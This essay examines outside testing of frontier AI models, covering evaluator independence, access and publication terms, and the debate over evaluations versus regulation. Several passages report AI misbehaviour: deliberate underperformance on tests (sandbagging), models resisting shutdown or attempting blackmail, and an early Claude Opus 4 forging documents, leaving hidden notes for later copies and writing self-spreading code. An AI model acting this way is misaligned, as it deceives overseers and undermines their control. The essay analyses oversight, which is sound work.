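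Readers disliked this part of the essay most. One compared AI evaluation to financial regulation, where the people who understand the system well enough to regulate it have often worked in it. That reader thought critics should point to decisions that evaluators got wrong rather than infer harm from someone's employment history. Another was irritated by a remark about who had shared a house with whom nine years earlier. Alfour replied that people hide their failings and that documenting them takes time, so one has to use evidence that is less accurate but harder to fake. A third reader partly agreed and thought a competent evaluator with no ties to this social circle would be a very good thing.

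Shared staff may make shared blind spots more likely, but they don't show that anyone softened a report. If they did, Alfour's partnership with Leahy would count against the two of them as independent critics. The more serious problem is that evaluators depend on companies for access, and the reader who defended the movement of staff agreed that this was the better criticism. Chan, who used to work at METR, has described the same pressure on the record. METR's blunt notice about its terms with OpenAI shows that this pressure doesn't prevent all criticism. But a company may tolerate complaints about process more easily than a public recommendation not to release its model. An evaluator that wanted to make such a recommendation would have to consider whether the company would invite it back.

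METR gives a partial answer in *Clarifying METR's Auditing Role*, where it says that its top priority is the science of evaluations and that it doesn't need to be an auditor to succeed. It wants to write test procedures that a government, a company's own team or another third party could use, which they could still do if METR itself is too close to the companies to judge them. But this doesn't address the impression that METR's name creates in the meantime.

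### Where the people and the money went

Critics also point to what evaluators could have been doing instead. They made this argument most fully in an exchange about Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, the company's main set of if-then commitments. Anthropic (2026) released the third version on 24 February, describing the policy as a "voluntary framework". The company had concluded that it would fall behind if it slowed down to put safeguards in place and its competitors did not. GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* reports a second reason for the change. Reaching a higher capability threshold would have triggered expensive safeguards or even a pause, so Anthropic had an incentive not to declare that it had reached one.

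Karnofsky led the work on the new version. In *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, a post he wrote in a personal capacity the same day, he said he expected some people to be upset that the company was moving away from hard commitments (Karnofsky, 2026). He noted that Anthropic had always been able to revise the policy, but conceded that it had been easy to think the company was binding itself. One commenter had thought so, and said that Anthropic employees had told them in almost every conversation on the subject that the policy was an explicit commitment and that people should hold the company to it.

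So at least one weak release condition did look stronger than it was. This only partly supports the critics, because company employees gave the false impression, not an outside evaluator.

Oliver Habryka, who runs LessWrong, the forum that hosted the exchange, drew a much broader lesson. He recalled that about three years earlier, people worried about AI had to choose between two plans. He and others wanted to tell policymakers that AI progress was already too fast and they should slow it down directly. The other side thought policymakers weren't ready to hear this, and proposed asking them and the companies to promise a slowdown if AI reached certain thresholds. Under that plan, evaluators such as METR and Apollo would measure what models could do (the "ifs"), and people inside companies and governments would write the promised responses (the "thens").

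Habryka says most people chose the second plan, and he guessed that about 60% of the field's talent and funding moved to plans like it. He thinks it has failed. No government adopted such a commitment, the few companies that tried something similar regretted it, and he has yet to see a workable policy proposal for tying a capability test to a legal trigger. He called the whole effort a huge waste of resources and urged people to advocate immediate measures instead.

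This objection differs from false reassurance, and it could hold even if nobody misread an evaluation. The formula for net value, I + sH − qR, leaves it out unless q is measured against a world in which the same people campaigned for a law. Suppose an evaluator's work is worth 2 units in total. If the same staff and money could have raised the chance of a rule worth 100 units by three percentage points, campaigning would have been worth an expected 3 units, so funding the evaluator was a mistake even though its work did some good.

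Barnes disputed how many people METR had drawn away from other work. She wrote that only about two or three of its current employees had worked full-time in technical AI safety before joining, and that she tries not to hire people away from other good projects. Another commenter named fourteen METR staff, including Barnes, who had been around AI safety for years, and thought most of them would otherwise be doing something related. Barnes replied that she had been counting only full-time technical jobs, which excluded most of the fourteen, and accepted that she had first overstated the point. For comparison, she listed about thirty experienced safety researchers who had gone to Anthropic.

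Her comparison is persuasive about technical researchers, but Habryka thinks entrepreneurs, generalists and good communicators are more valuable at present. These are the people who might otherwise have been lobbying. He agreed that METR had absorbed less talent than Anthropic or OpenAI, but ranked METR and Apollo next. Someone objected that UK AISI is much larger than either. That hardly weakens his argument, because UK AISI is also an evaluator.

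Karnofsky disputed more of the history. He said that evaluations came before if-then commitments, attracted more resources at almost every point, and had benefits that didn't depend on those commitments. He also doubted that most people in AI safety worked on either. Habryka had supported his estimate by saying that nearly half of the field's safety talent works at Anthropic, and that most safety work there was organised around the scaling policy. When Karnofsky said this didn't sound remotely right, Habryka lowered the share of Anthropic's work he attributed to the policy to roughly 15% to 20%. If half of the field works at Anthropic, that is 7.5% to 10% of the field. These are all guesses by well-informed people, but the revision removes much of the support for "most".

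They also disagreed about politics. Karnofsky admitted that political will for slowing AI had fallen well short of his hopes, and that some of the original hopes for the scaling policies now looked untenable. But he thought events had gone even worse for people who wanted an immediate slowdown. He had seen almost no support for limiting the size of training runs or slowing AI immediately, and more support for rules based on evaluations. He also thought a global pause in 2023 would have been worse than a later one, because it would have deprived researchers of useful years of work with current models while hardly reducing the risk.

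Habryka answered that he had never proposed a sudden pause in 2023. By direct regulation he meant measures such as liability for harm caused by AI, a halt to new data centres, or taxes on the chips that companies use. He had heard more members of Congress propose such measures than conditional rules. He thought California's failed bill had come closest to success because of its liability provisions, and that it had not relied on evaluations, though Barnes remembers that it would have required some. Habryka and Karnofsky both cite European rules in support of their positions. Habryka points out that the EU's AI Act imposes duties on developers straight away, while Karnofsky points to the testing and safeguards in its code of practice.

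Karnofsky thought Habryka was comparing a broad category, all regulation that might slow AI down, with the narrow aim of getting companies and governments to adopt scaling policies. Comparing two narrow aims, he said that an explicit slowdown has made no progress, while some laws resemble scaling policies. Comparing two broad approaches, he thought testing models and adding safeguards had still made more progress, both in legislation and inside companies. This seems right about what has passed so far, but it doesn't show what a few hundred more people campaigning for direct regulation would have achieved, which is what Habryka's argument depends on.

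Campaigners have a reason to think that demand could grow. Alfour (2026), in *The Spectre haunting the "AI Safety" Community*, argues that most policymakers and members of the public haven't heard of extinction risks from superintelligence, while most AI policy organisations act as though the difficulty were persuading them. If he is right, the weak demand that Karnofsky observed may partly result from the choice Habryka regrets. Otherwise, moving the evaluators' staff into campaigning would have achieved little and meant losing their tests.

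Habryka's list of useful measures includes "extensive auditing requirements", and somebody would need to know how to carry out those audits. He also said he was glad that METR's staff had begun to call publicly for regulation, and that he generally thinks helping people understand what is going on makes things better. He objects to the proportion of people who chose to work on evaluation and to what they hoped it would achieve.

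### Evidence that arrives without a demand

Holly Elmore, who founded the campaign group PauseAI US, rejects the idea that evidence will persuade people by itself. Responding to a new benchmark in early 2025, she wrote that people had once expected evaluation results to shock lawmakers into action, or to give AI safety credibility without the work of building public agreement. She thinks no scientific result will replace advocacy, because most people know too little about frontier AI to see what a finding implies, and neither the law nor society has much precedent for risks of this kind. A finding therefore has to come with a recommendation, a policy and a means of enforcement. In March 2025 she recorded an interview about the value of evaluations, and she released her side of it in *Low effort podcast #3* (Elmore, 2026) as context for what she called her "scathing" posts.

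ControlAI's experience supports a modest version of this. Alfour says the group gets more use from the 2023 experts' warning than from technical results presented without context. When it cites technical results, it tends to choose a report by the research group Palisade on models resisting shutdown, or findings by Anthropic, a frontier company, on models attempting blackmail. These results seem to help because campaigners attach their own demands to them, and probably also because legislators can picture a machine refusing to be switched off more easily than they can picture an 11-hour time horizon.

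The usual reply is that experts need evaluations for their own work. One commenter narrowed this to two uses: showing when AI systems can do safety research themselves, and supporting a developer's case that a model isn't yet capable of something dangerous. This commenter had almost entirely given up on governments and expected companies to make all the important decisions. To someone that pessimistic, false reassurance does little harm, because they expect no good law for it to prevent. Elmore's criticism matters most to people who still think legislators might act.

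### Taking part in what would happen anyway

Some critics would object to taking part even if it made no noticeable difference. In *It Makes No Difference Whether or Not I Do It* (1975), the philosopher Jonathan Glover examined the excuses that a harm will happen anyway and that one's own share in it is too small to matter. He imagined a hundred armed bandits raiding a village where a hundred people each have a bowl of a hundred beans. If every bandit takes one bean from each bowl, no villager can notice what any single bandit took, but the whole village goes hungry. Glover held that each bandit is responsible for a share of that hunger. A critic could say the same of evaluators, since each report may add too little reassurance to measure while years of reports add a lot. The best answer is that the bandits only do harm, while evaluators also produce information and warnings, and small benefits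 add up just as small harms do. An evaluator who withdrew only to avoid sharing responsibility for harm might leave the public worse off. That answer works only if the accumulated benefits outweigh the accumulated reassurance, so evidence about both is still needed.

The excuse is also hard to trust because nobody can observe what would have happened otherwise, so people tend to imagine the alternative that suits them. *What just happened?* describes "extremely motivated reasoning about counterfactuals" inside companies trying to build human-level AI, where it helped people deceive themselves and others about why they were doing work labelled as alignment. Evaluators face a milder version of this temptation, because their jobs look more worthwhile if release is inevitable and their reports do no harm. Their critics are susceptible too, since Habryka's alternative history, in which the same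 people went to talk to legislators and got results, can't be observed either.

### Ten releases and one bill

Suppose that frontier companies release ten models over the next three years, and that outside testing changes neither the date nor the condition of any release. In one scenario, no outsiders test the models. In the other, METR, Apollo and UK AISI test all ten and publish what they are allowed to.

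Legislators then consider a bill that would let a regulator block the eleventh model. If nobody tested the earlier models, the bill's opponents have only the companies' word that the existing system is good enough. If outsiders did test them, the opponents can cite ten reports as evidence that companies already submit to independent testing, and argue that a law would only add cost. But the bill's supporters can also use those reports, along with tests that the regulator could adopt and expert witnesses who have examined the models.

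Defenders of evaluation expect the ten reports to help the bill's supporters more than its opponents. Critics expect the reverse, and therefore think the reports make the bill more likely to fail, which would leave the weak, voluntary release conditions in place. They can believe this and still accept that all ten releases were inevitable.

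## The conditional view: scrutiny is worth having only on certain terms

Several evaluators hold a view between the defenders' and the critics'. They think outside scrutiny can be very useful or nearly worthless, depending on what the company lets an evaluator see and what the evaluator may then tell others. On this view, one can't say whether METR should work with OpenAI without reading the contract.

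Barnes described to 80,000 Hours in 2025 how a test can be worthless. Her example was OpenAI's o1, which reasons at length before it answers, and whose reasoning OpenAI mostly kept hidden. Such a model might recognise a test of dangerous abilities, work out that a high score would cause a problem for OpenAI, and do a mediocre job on purpose. Barnes didn't think this was very likely. But an evaluator who can't read the reasoning couldn't tell a weak model from a dangerous one that was underperforming on purpose, so anyone who trusted the result would be relying on what they already believed.

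Some invented numbers show what is at stake. Suppose people think there is a 20% chance that a new model has a certain dangerous ability. Call that chance p, and let d be the chance that a test finds the ability if the model has it. If the test never raises a false alarm, the chance that the model is dangerous after a clean result is:

p(1 − d) / (1 − pd)

If a good test, with d at 50%, finds nothing, the chance falls from 20% to about 11%, but with a poor test, with d at 10%, it falls only to about 18%. Someone who knows only that respected outsiders found nothing can't tell which kind of test they ran. If that person mistakes a poor test for a good one, they will put the risk at about 11% when it is about 18%. That seven-point difference is one way to measure the harm a single report can do by lending unearned legitimacy.

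An evaluator can shrink that gap by getting enough access and time to raise d, or by telling readers how low d was. Most of the terms evaluators ask for do one or the other.

### What each term is for

Evaluators ask first for access to the model without its usual restrictions. A safeguard that makes a model refuse a request can hide its ability to carry it out, and somebody who gets round the safeguard or steals the model could still use that ability. Evaluators also want to see the model's reasoning, for the reason Barnes gave. The Future of Life Institute (2026), a non-profit that campaigns on the dangers of AI, points to METR's preliminary evaluation of o3, another OpenAI model. METR warned that its set-up was "not robust to sandbagging" (deliberate underperformance) and that it had little access to information it needed to interpret the results. According to the institute, evaluators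 can usually only query a model and read its answers, and can't examine what happens inside it.

Information from inside the company matters too. Training records can show whether the developer rewarded a model for behaviour that happens to pass the tests. Employees can help outside evaluators find their blind spots, as Sydney Von Arx, who founded the AI safety research group Nightingale, says in Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026). This information can also correct false alarms, so companies have some reason to provide it.

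Evaluators who worked inside a company and could read every internal document would still be limited by their tests. Alex Mallen works at Redwood Research, a non-profit that studies how people might lose control of AI systems. In NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026), he said it was very difficult to learn much from results beyond the specific settings of the test. Anka Reuel, who studies evaluations at Stanford, thought they were becoming less accurate as AI systems became more complex.

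Evaluators need time partly because they often don't know at the start what they are missing. When METR and Redwood investigated the Hugging Face break-in, they planned to spend two days at OpenAI. According to Reuters' *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews*, they spent six days there over three visits. They noticed gaps in the data, and OpenAI supplied a more complete set of transcripts only on the last visit. If they had kept to the original schedule, they would have written their report from an incomplete record.

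The right to publish prevents a company from choosing which findings the public hears. If evaluators wrote ten reports on a company's models and three described serious problems, a company with a veto could release only the other seven. All seven might be accurate, but readers would get a badly distorted picture of the company and wouldn't know that the other three reports existed.

Companies rarely need a veto over whole reports, because they can use confidentiality terms instead. Reuters saw a contract that can bar evaluators from publishing confidential information without the company's consent. Technology companies commonly impose such terms on the firms they work with. But a fact the company regards as a trade secret, such as how it trained a model, may be what makes the model risky.

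An evaluator may also have the right to publish but hesitate to use it. METR and Redwood edited the structure, emphasis, clarity and tone of their Hugging Face report in response to OpenAI's comments, and OpenAI redacted non-public information. The evaluators stood by their findings, said that nothing else important to their conclusions had been removed, and praised the access they eventually got. But they said that in drafting, editing and redacting, they made some judgement calls with an eye to the risk of deterring developers from inviting outsiders in after serious incidents.

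This admission was candid, and it is better evidence of the pressure on evaluators than anything in Alfour's essay. It is hard to say what they should have done instead. Barnes had told 80,000 Hours that she really wanted to avoid penalising companies for being more transparent, which is understandable, since the companies that disclose most give their critics the most material. This concern probably does little harm if it affects only an evaluator's tone, but outsiders have no good way to check whether that is all it affects.

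Some redactions are reasonable, so evaluators also want the right to say what they had to leave out. In November 2026 METR published a review of how fast Anthropic was improving its models. In a post that ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) reproduced, Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish wrote, "We redacted a lot". He accepted that this made METR's work harder to check, but argued that the missing details were commercially sensitive and would have shown other companies how to go faster, which would have made the risks worse. According to Scripps News' *Anthropic is reportedly rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls*, the redactions limited how METR could communicate its more detailed estimates. Readers can't see those estimates, but they know roughly what is missing, so they can trust the published conclusion a little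 less.

An evaluator that needs a company's fees has a reason to keep the company happy. METR can afford to assess risks unpaid because it has donors. In August 2026 it reported about $71 million in new funding commitments over six months, which few other groups could raise. *A plan to fund independent assessments of general purpose AI*, in Tech Policy Press, proposes that frontier companies pay into a common fund, since philanthropy is unpredictable and too small to support the whole field. Evaluators would then not depend on the company they were testing. But all the money would still come from the industry, so the fund would do less to protect an evaluator whose findings embarrassed every company at once.

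Evaluators also worry about having other business with the companies they assess. In September 2026 a group of them published an open letter setting out minimum conditions for embedded evaluation, which more than 200 researchers have signed, including Geoffrey Hinton. The letter calls for independent control of findings, broad access and protection from retaliation. According to Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue*, it also argues that embedded evaluators shouldn't have other significant commercial business with the companies they assess. A consultancy that evaluates a client's models for free could still lose a lot of other work if its findings offended the client.

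Finally, the findings have to reach somebody who can act on them in time. A report that goes only to a company's researchers may lead them to fix a fault and make the release safer, but the public and legislators learn nothing from it. If the people who decide on releases never see it, it may not help much inside the company either.

*Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) combines many of these demands in its definition of an audit. A third party with deep and secure access to non-public information must rigorously check a developer's safety and security claims and evaluate its systems and practices against relevant standards. The paper proposes four AI Assurance Levels, which range from a time-limited audit of a system to continuous checking that would hold up even against deception. It concludes that even the best current assessments lack features that are standard in more established industries.

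Such a scale could help with the problem in the invented example. A reader told that a model had passed an audit at the lowest level would have some idea how much to trust the result, whereas "independently tested" could mean almost anything. But the label would help only if companies used it honestly and readers learned what the levels meant.

### What Anthropic and OpenAI agreed to

In September 2026 both companies promised much wider access. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, said that outside evaluators should be able to publish their key findings "without editorial control". Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, pledged on 12 September that OpenAI would do the same as Anthropic, and spoke of "employee-like access". Days later, OpenAI said that assessors should have editorial independence.

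The negotiations were harder than these statements suggested. Two people familiar with them told Reuters that as late as 5 October both companies were seeking strict editorial control over what evaluators could publish. The companies worried that embedded evaluators might carry secrets to competitors. One measure under discussion was to have company employees watch the evaluators work, which would presumably have made it hard for evaluators to talk privately with staff. Anthropic replied that this account did not accurately describe all of its discussions, and that evaluators it had worked with before controlled their own conclusions and what they published. OpenAI said it was not seeking approval rights over the full text of reports.

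Anthropic then announced an agreement with METR on 15 October. Reuters' *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push* gives the main terms. Six METR employees have office space, company hardware and access to internal systems roughly equal to that of Anthropic's own risk assessment teams. Anthropic can't veto their findings about risks, incidents or the company's practices. It can require redactions in narrowly defined categories, and METR can publicly object to these redactions without revealing the withheld material.

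Customer data, legally privileged information and the architecture of the models remain off limits. Clubic's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* explains that Anthropic fears leaks about architecture because evaluators may also work for other companies, but that it generally tries to share such details, after internal approval, when there is a strong enough reason. METR has also separated the team from its other staff, so even METR researchers working with Anthropic on other projects can't see the team's work.

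Anthropic compares the arrangement to bank supervision, in which regulators place examiners inside large banks, but admits that the parallel is imperfect. The biggest difference is that Anthropic invited METR, while a bank doesn't choose its examiners and can't dismiss them.

METR has the highest of three levels of access that Anthropic is developing. Evaluators at the lowest level carry out narrow investigations and need approval to publish. Those at the middle level get more information and can publish without approval, subject to redactions that they may challenge publicly. The biosecurity non-profit SecureBio is at the lowest level for now, and Anthropic says it will consider giving it more access. Anthropic told Reuters that it reserves the right to approve reports by new evaluators while they learn how its models work and build a relationship with the company.

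That may be a sensible way to build trust with a newcomer. It also lets Anthropic truthfully say that several outside organisations evaluate its work, although at least one of them needs Anthropic's permission to publish.

Accenture fits the evaluators' conditions less well. In September Anthropic named Faculty, Accenture's specialist AI business, as its first embedded evaluator, before the details of access and reporting were settled. Anthropic pays for the work directly, and Tom's Guide notes that Anthropic and Accenture have run a joint business group under a partnership announced in December 2025. This looks like the sort of commercial tie the open letter warns against. It is also hard to reconcile with Anthropic's own requirements for evaluators, which according to Clubic include having no financial or operational dependence on the company. Accenture could perhaps answer that it is too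 large to depend on any one client, but part of its business still benefits when customers trust Claude.

On 16 November, OpenAI signed agreements with the assessors Apollo Research, METR, Goodfire and Transluce, a non-profit AI research lab. According to OpenAI's announcement, quoted in ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*, they will get some of the resources OpenAI's own researchers use, depending on what each evaluation needs. These include source code, training data, monitoring systems and model checkpoints (versions of a model saved at different points in its training).

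The reported terms of the two companies' agreements compare as follows.

| Evaluator | Subject and access | Publication |
|---|---|---|
| METR at Anthropic | Risks, incidents and company practices; access close to that of internal risk teams | No veto; narrow redactions that METR can challenge publicly |
| SecureBio at Anthropic | The chemical and biological weapons chapter of the August 2026 risk report | Needs Anthropic's approval |
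| Accenture's Faculty at Anthropic | Model evaluations and adversarial testing; less access than METR | More limited rights than METR |
| Apollo at OpenAI | Whether models covertly work against their developers; selected models, records and staff, for four months | Two reports; OpenAI may ask for redactions, but not because a finding is unfavourable |
| METR at OpenAI | Misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run; a second assessment, of monitoring, is planned | Can publish after OpenAI redacts confidential information |
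| Transluce at OpenAI | Gaps in OpenAI's own alignment evaluations | Can publish after OpenAI redacts confidential information |
| Goodfire at OpenAI | What happens inside models during training | Mainly for OpenAI's researchers, with some findings made public |

At OpenAI, METR is to examine reinforcement learning, which is training that rewards a model for successful behaviour. METR can set its own priorities and devise its own experiments, but only within the agreed run. Apollo's subject is narrower. It will assess four claims, including that training gave the models no incentive to undermine human control and that OpenAI could detect the reasoning behind any attempt to do so.

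In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, the AI commentator Zvi Mowshowitz (2026) thought people should be glad about the agreements, since the partners are credible and OpenAI signed voluntarily. But he judged that the agreements did not meet Altman's commitment to employee-level access. OpenAI had presented them as fulfilling the White House Accord, a voluntary agreement between leading AI companies and President Trump, without mentioning Altman's stronger pledge. This looked to him like a retreat, though he hoped the pilot would be a step towards the original promise.

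Von Arx told Boise State Public Radio that only two of the four assessors seemed to be allowed to talk to employees, and that none could read OpenAI's internal Slack. Apollo can speak freely only to employees OpenAI has approved in advance, and must involve OpenAI before having a substantive conversation with anyone else who gets in touch. OpenAI answered that assessors can ask to speak to more people, that no standards yet exist for embedded evaluation, and that it expects to deepen the relationships over time.

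Mowshowitz is right about the pledge. Few employees are limited to speaking with approved colleagues, about agreed subjects, for four months. The work can still be useful, because a team with the right training records may answer a specific question better than one free to look around the company, and Apollo's four claims are important. But treating a good assessment of those claims as a general inspection of OpenAI would be misleading, because the assessors are unlikely to find a problem that nobody thought to include in the contract.

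Apollo's publication terms deal with this danger fairly well. According to Mowshowitz, its reports will set out their limitations, including questions that Apollo couldn't assess. OpenAI may remove evidence that supports a conclusion, but Apollo can explain how this affects readers' ability to judge the conclusion. The rule is stricter for anything Apollo learns in conversation with employees, which it can publish only if OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo establishes it independently. If OpenAI refuses to confirm something, Apollo can say so and explain how the refusal limits its conclusions.

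UA.News' *OpenAI to embed six Apollo researchers to assess AI safety* adds that OpenAI can withhold material for reasons of security, intellectual property or technical difficulty. Apollo called the pilot an ambitious first step towards wider rights.

### The dismissals at OpenAI

Shortly before these agreements, OpenAI fired three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Mikita Balesni and Jasmine Wang. Korbak had been its main technical contact for METR during the Hugging Face investigation. In an 8 October post reproduced in The Indian Express's *OpenAI defends firing of 3 AI safety researchers* (2026), he wrote that OpenAI had told him verbally, without giving details, that it was firing him because of the way he communicated with METR. "To be clear, talking to METR was my job", he added. He believed the real reason was his months of warnings that OpenAI was losing the ability to monitor its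 agents' reasoning.

Balesni said that in his exit call OpenAI told him it no longer trusted him because he was speaking too much to outside safety organisations. He took this to imply that he had leaked intellectual property, which he denied. KJZZ's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* (2026) reported that he worried OpenAI would use the dismissals as an excuse to cut ties with METR.

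OpenAI rejects this account. In a statement reproduced in Financial Express' *OpenAI defends firing three safety researchers after 'significant breach of trust'*, its research leaders said the three had violated clear policies on handling sensitive information. They said the investigation had found a significant breach of trust beyond what the researchers described in their published letter, and that the firings had nothing to do with raising safety concerns. OpenAI did not say publicly what the further breach was. It also said it remained committed to embedding outside assessors, and it signed with METR in November, so Balesni's specific fear did not come true.

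The public evidence doesn't show who is right. A company can keep a personnel matter private for good reasons or to hide bad ones. But the effect on evaluators depends only partly on who is right. An employee who knows only that three colleagues lost their jobs, and that two of them say OpenAI cited their contact with outside groups, may decide that it is safer to say less to METR. The researchers' letter asked OpenAI to set out clearly how employees may work with outside safety organisations. In *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers*, Mowshowitz thought that clear and good rules on this would be an important early test of the company, since it would have expressed support for the letter's requests even if it didn't mean it.

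OpenAI's list of approved contacts may reassure the people on it, who now know they can talk to Apollo. It does much less for an engineer who has noticed something worrying but isn't on the list, because Apollo has to bring OpenAI into that conversation. The day before Anthropic announced its agreement, METR proposed that developers allow private interviews with staff. The dismissals help explain why an evaluator would want that permission in writing.

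### When refusing has force

If terms matter this much, an evaluator should presumably turn down bad ones, but the company can then go to somebody else. Suppose METR refuses a three-day test with no right to publish, and a consultancy accepts it. The model still comes out on schedule, the system card still mentions independent testing, and the testers are less likely to have found anything. METR might conclude that it should have accepted, since a poor test was going to happen anyway and METR would at least have run it well.

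This argument applies the counterfactual defence to a weak evaluation instead of a dangerous release. Like the original defence, it leaves out how much people trust each evaluator's name.

In the earlier example, suppose that on these bad terms METR would find a dangerous ability 10% of the time and the consultancy 2% of the time. If the initial risk estimate is 20%, a clean result from METR justifies lowering it to about 18.4%, and one from the consultancy to about 19.7%. Using METR instead of the consultancy therefore gives a careful reader a little more than one percentage point of extra reassurance. But suppose the public lowers its estimate to 11% when it hears METR's name, and would have lowered it only to 17% for a consultancy it had never heard of. The unearned trust is then about seven points with METR and less than three with the consultancy, so METR would do better to refuse.

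If the public trusts every outside tester equally, and goes to 11% in both cases, METR should instead take the job, because the unearned trust is about seven points with METR and almost nine with the consultancy. Refusal makes most sense for evaluators with a strong reputation, and only if people notice who did the work. They are less likely to notice when a system card refers only briefly to "third-party testing".

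An evaluator also has to think about future contracts. If METR always accepts poor terms because a laxer evaluator would otherwise take the work, companies will learn that they needn't offer better ones. An occasional refusal can be worthwhile, even if the immediate result is a worse test, provided that it leads to better terms later. Whether it does will depend on how badly the company wants that particular evaluator.

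In autumn 2026 there were signs that evaluators had some bargaining power. Anthropic's negotiating position seems to have softened between 5 and 15 October. By then Amodei had publicly promised evaluators freedom from editorial control, many researchers had signed the open letter, and Reuters was asking questions. Anthropic was also preparing to sell shares to the public. Announcing an embedded evaluator that couldn't publish would have embarrassed the company, and it would have been more embarrassing if METR had walked away and said why. None of this proves that Anthropic shifted because it feared a refusal, but it had more to lose from one than it would have a year earlier.

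METR was also in a good position to refuse, because it doesn't depend on fees from the companies and few organisations could have replaced it. Refusing would be much harder for a small start-up that needs the contract, or a researcher who hopes for a job at the company. A shared minimum such as the open letter may help them, because a company that offers worse terms has to find an evaluator that hasn't signed. But it probably can, since many consultancies test software and most have no reason to sign.

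A refusal has much less effect if nobody hears about it. Outsiders who notice that METR didn't test a model can't tell whether it rejected the terms, was too busy or was never invited. An evaluator that wants its refusals to have an effect has to publish its conditions beforehand and be free to say that a company wouldn't meet them. METR has published conditions, in a July 2026 post on the access that outsiders might need after an incident and in its October proposal. It can say that a company wouldn't meet them only if it hasn't already signed a confidentiality agreement that covers the negotiations.

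There is also a case for accepting imperfect terms and trying to improve them from inside. METR and Redwood could reasonably have declined a two-day visit to investigate something as complicated as the Hugging Face break-in. They went, found the data incomplete, and got more time and better records. Accepting such terms is safer if the evaluator keeps the right to describe what it couldn't see. Otherwise, readers may never learn that it lacked time, access or cooperation.

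The right to publish caveats does not guarantee that readers will notice them, as the misreading of METR's 2023 pilots showed. An evaluator that expects this to happen again has a reason to refuse the work, even if its contract lets it publish every caveat.

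## Would companies release the same models without outside scrutiny?

An evaluator that turns down bad terms also gives up any chance of changing the release. How much it gives up depends on what the company would have done without it. People who say that companies would release their models regardless may mean any of four things:

1. The company would release the model at all.
2. It would release it on the same date.
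3. It would release it with the same safeguards.
4. It would release it to the same users.

Outside intervention can change when a model is available and what it does, even if the company still releases it. Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 on 9 June 2026, withdrew it three days later because of a US government order, and brought it back on 1 July with an extra safeguard. Customers lost the model for nearly three weeks, and it handled fewer of their requests when it returned.

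Clearing evaluators of blame for a dangerous model being public requires only the claim that the company would have released it anyway. The full defence sets s to zero in the formula for net value, which requires all four claims.

### Releases that did not wait for an outsider

The best-supported claim is that companies would release their models at all, because for a while they did so with hardly any outside testing. In February 2023 OpenAI said efforts like its own should submit to independent audits before releasing new systems, and promised more detail that year. By spring 2024 it had apparently added little, and METR had not had special access to OpenAI's or Anthropic's models since the first half of 2023. Anthropic said working with METR had required significant science and engineering support from its staff. Google DeepMind did somewhat more, paying outside groups to test a version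 of Gemini 1.5 Pro over several weeks and letting them switch off its safety filters but not fine-tune it.

Those models were much weaker than today's, so the early history is a poor guide to what companies would do now. A company that released a chatbot in 2023 without outside testing might not do the same with a model that can break into other firms' computers.

Companies were still releasing models before publishing their system cards in 2025. Fortune (2025) reported that critics had faulted Google and OpenAI because the cards for their latest models were late or missing. Outsiders may have tested a model that has no card, but the missing card shows that the company was willing to sell the model before the public could find out whether they had.

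By late 2026 outside testing had become normal at the largest companies. Mowshowitz, in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, thinks it would now be insane for them to skip it, though he adds that the tests needn't have any teeth. It is hard to say which 2026 models went without outside testing. METR's posts up to 5 November include pre-deployment evaluations of only two models from 2026, GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 5.5, and none of Claude Fable 5, GPT-6 Sol or GPT-6 Luna. But other testers disclose less than METR. UK AISI publishes only a selection of its results. Its American counterpart, a Commerce Department centre known until recently as the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), has stopped publishing research altogether, according to Associated Press' *Staff at U.S. Center for AI Safety Are Reporting* (2026). A model missing from METR's list may therefore have been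 tested thoroughly without the public hearing about it.

Developers that let anyone download their models have even less need of an outsider's approval. METR tested the DeepSeek and Qwen models only after they were released, so it had no opportunity to influence the releases, though someone else may have tested the models earlier.

On 22 September 2026, Anthropic launched Claude Opus 5.5 and OpenAI launched GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna. UK AISI had typically tested such models before release. This time, according to *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models* (Kelly, 2026), the White House had reportedly asked both companies not to share them with the British until American officials had tested them. This was close to an experiment, because a respected evaluator was left out for a political reason unrelated to the models' safety, and the companies launched them anyway.

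This is decent evidence that neither company treats UK AISI's test as a condition of release. It is weaker evidence about outside testing in general, because METR had tested Opus 5.5 and the US government wanted to test all three.

### The pledge that Anthropic dropped

A company's own policy is also evidence of what it would do. Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy used to commit it to halt development if its models outpaced its safety procedures. *Anthropic narrows AI safety policy pledge* (Shapero, 2026) reported that the February 2026 version removed that commitment. Anthropic was worried about falling behind, and it also argued that if one developer paused alone, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace" and the world might be less safe.

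A company uses the same kind of reasoning as the counterfactual defence when it argues that stopping would do little good because others will go ahead anyway. Each company that accepts this argument makes it more convincing to its competitors, who can point to one more developer that won't stop. Releases may therefore look inevitable partly because companies expect them to happen.

The change supports the claim that Anthropic would release a model at all, but less strongly than it first appears. The old pledge never gave an outsider the power to stop anything, since Anthropic decided for itself whether its safeguards were adequate. A company that no longer promises to pause may also still do so, and nine months after the change Anthropic was holding back new models.

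### What happened after outsiders found a problem

Apollo Research has given the clearest public advice against releasing a model. Anthropic hired it to test an early version of Claude Opus 4 for sabotage and deception. According to Anthropic's system card of May 2025, Apollo found that this version used strategic deception more than any other frontier model it had studied. In some tests the model forged legal documents, left hidden notes for later copies of itself or tried to write self-spreading programs, all to undermine its developers. Apollo thought these attempts would probably have failed, and that the model wasn't capable enough to cause a catastrophe this way. Apollo still advised against deploying this version "either internally or externally".

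Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 that month. It says the version Apollo tested was far too willing to obey harmful instructions, a fault it hadn't yet dealt with. It also says that in most of the tests, Apollo told the model to pursue some goal "at any cost". Based on its own tests of similar situations, Anthropic believes the final model behaves roughly like others already in use, but it has no results for that model on Apollo's tests. Asking Apollo to run them again would have been the obvious way to find out whether the fix had worked.

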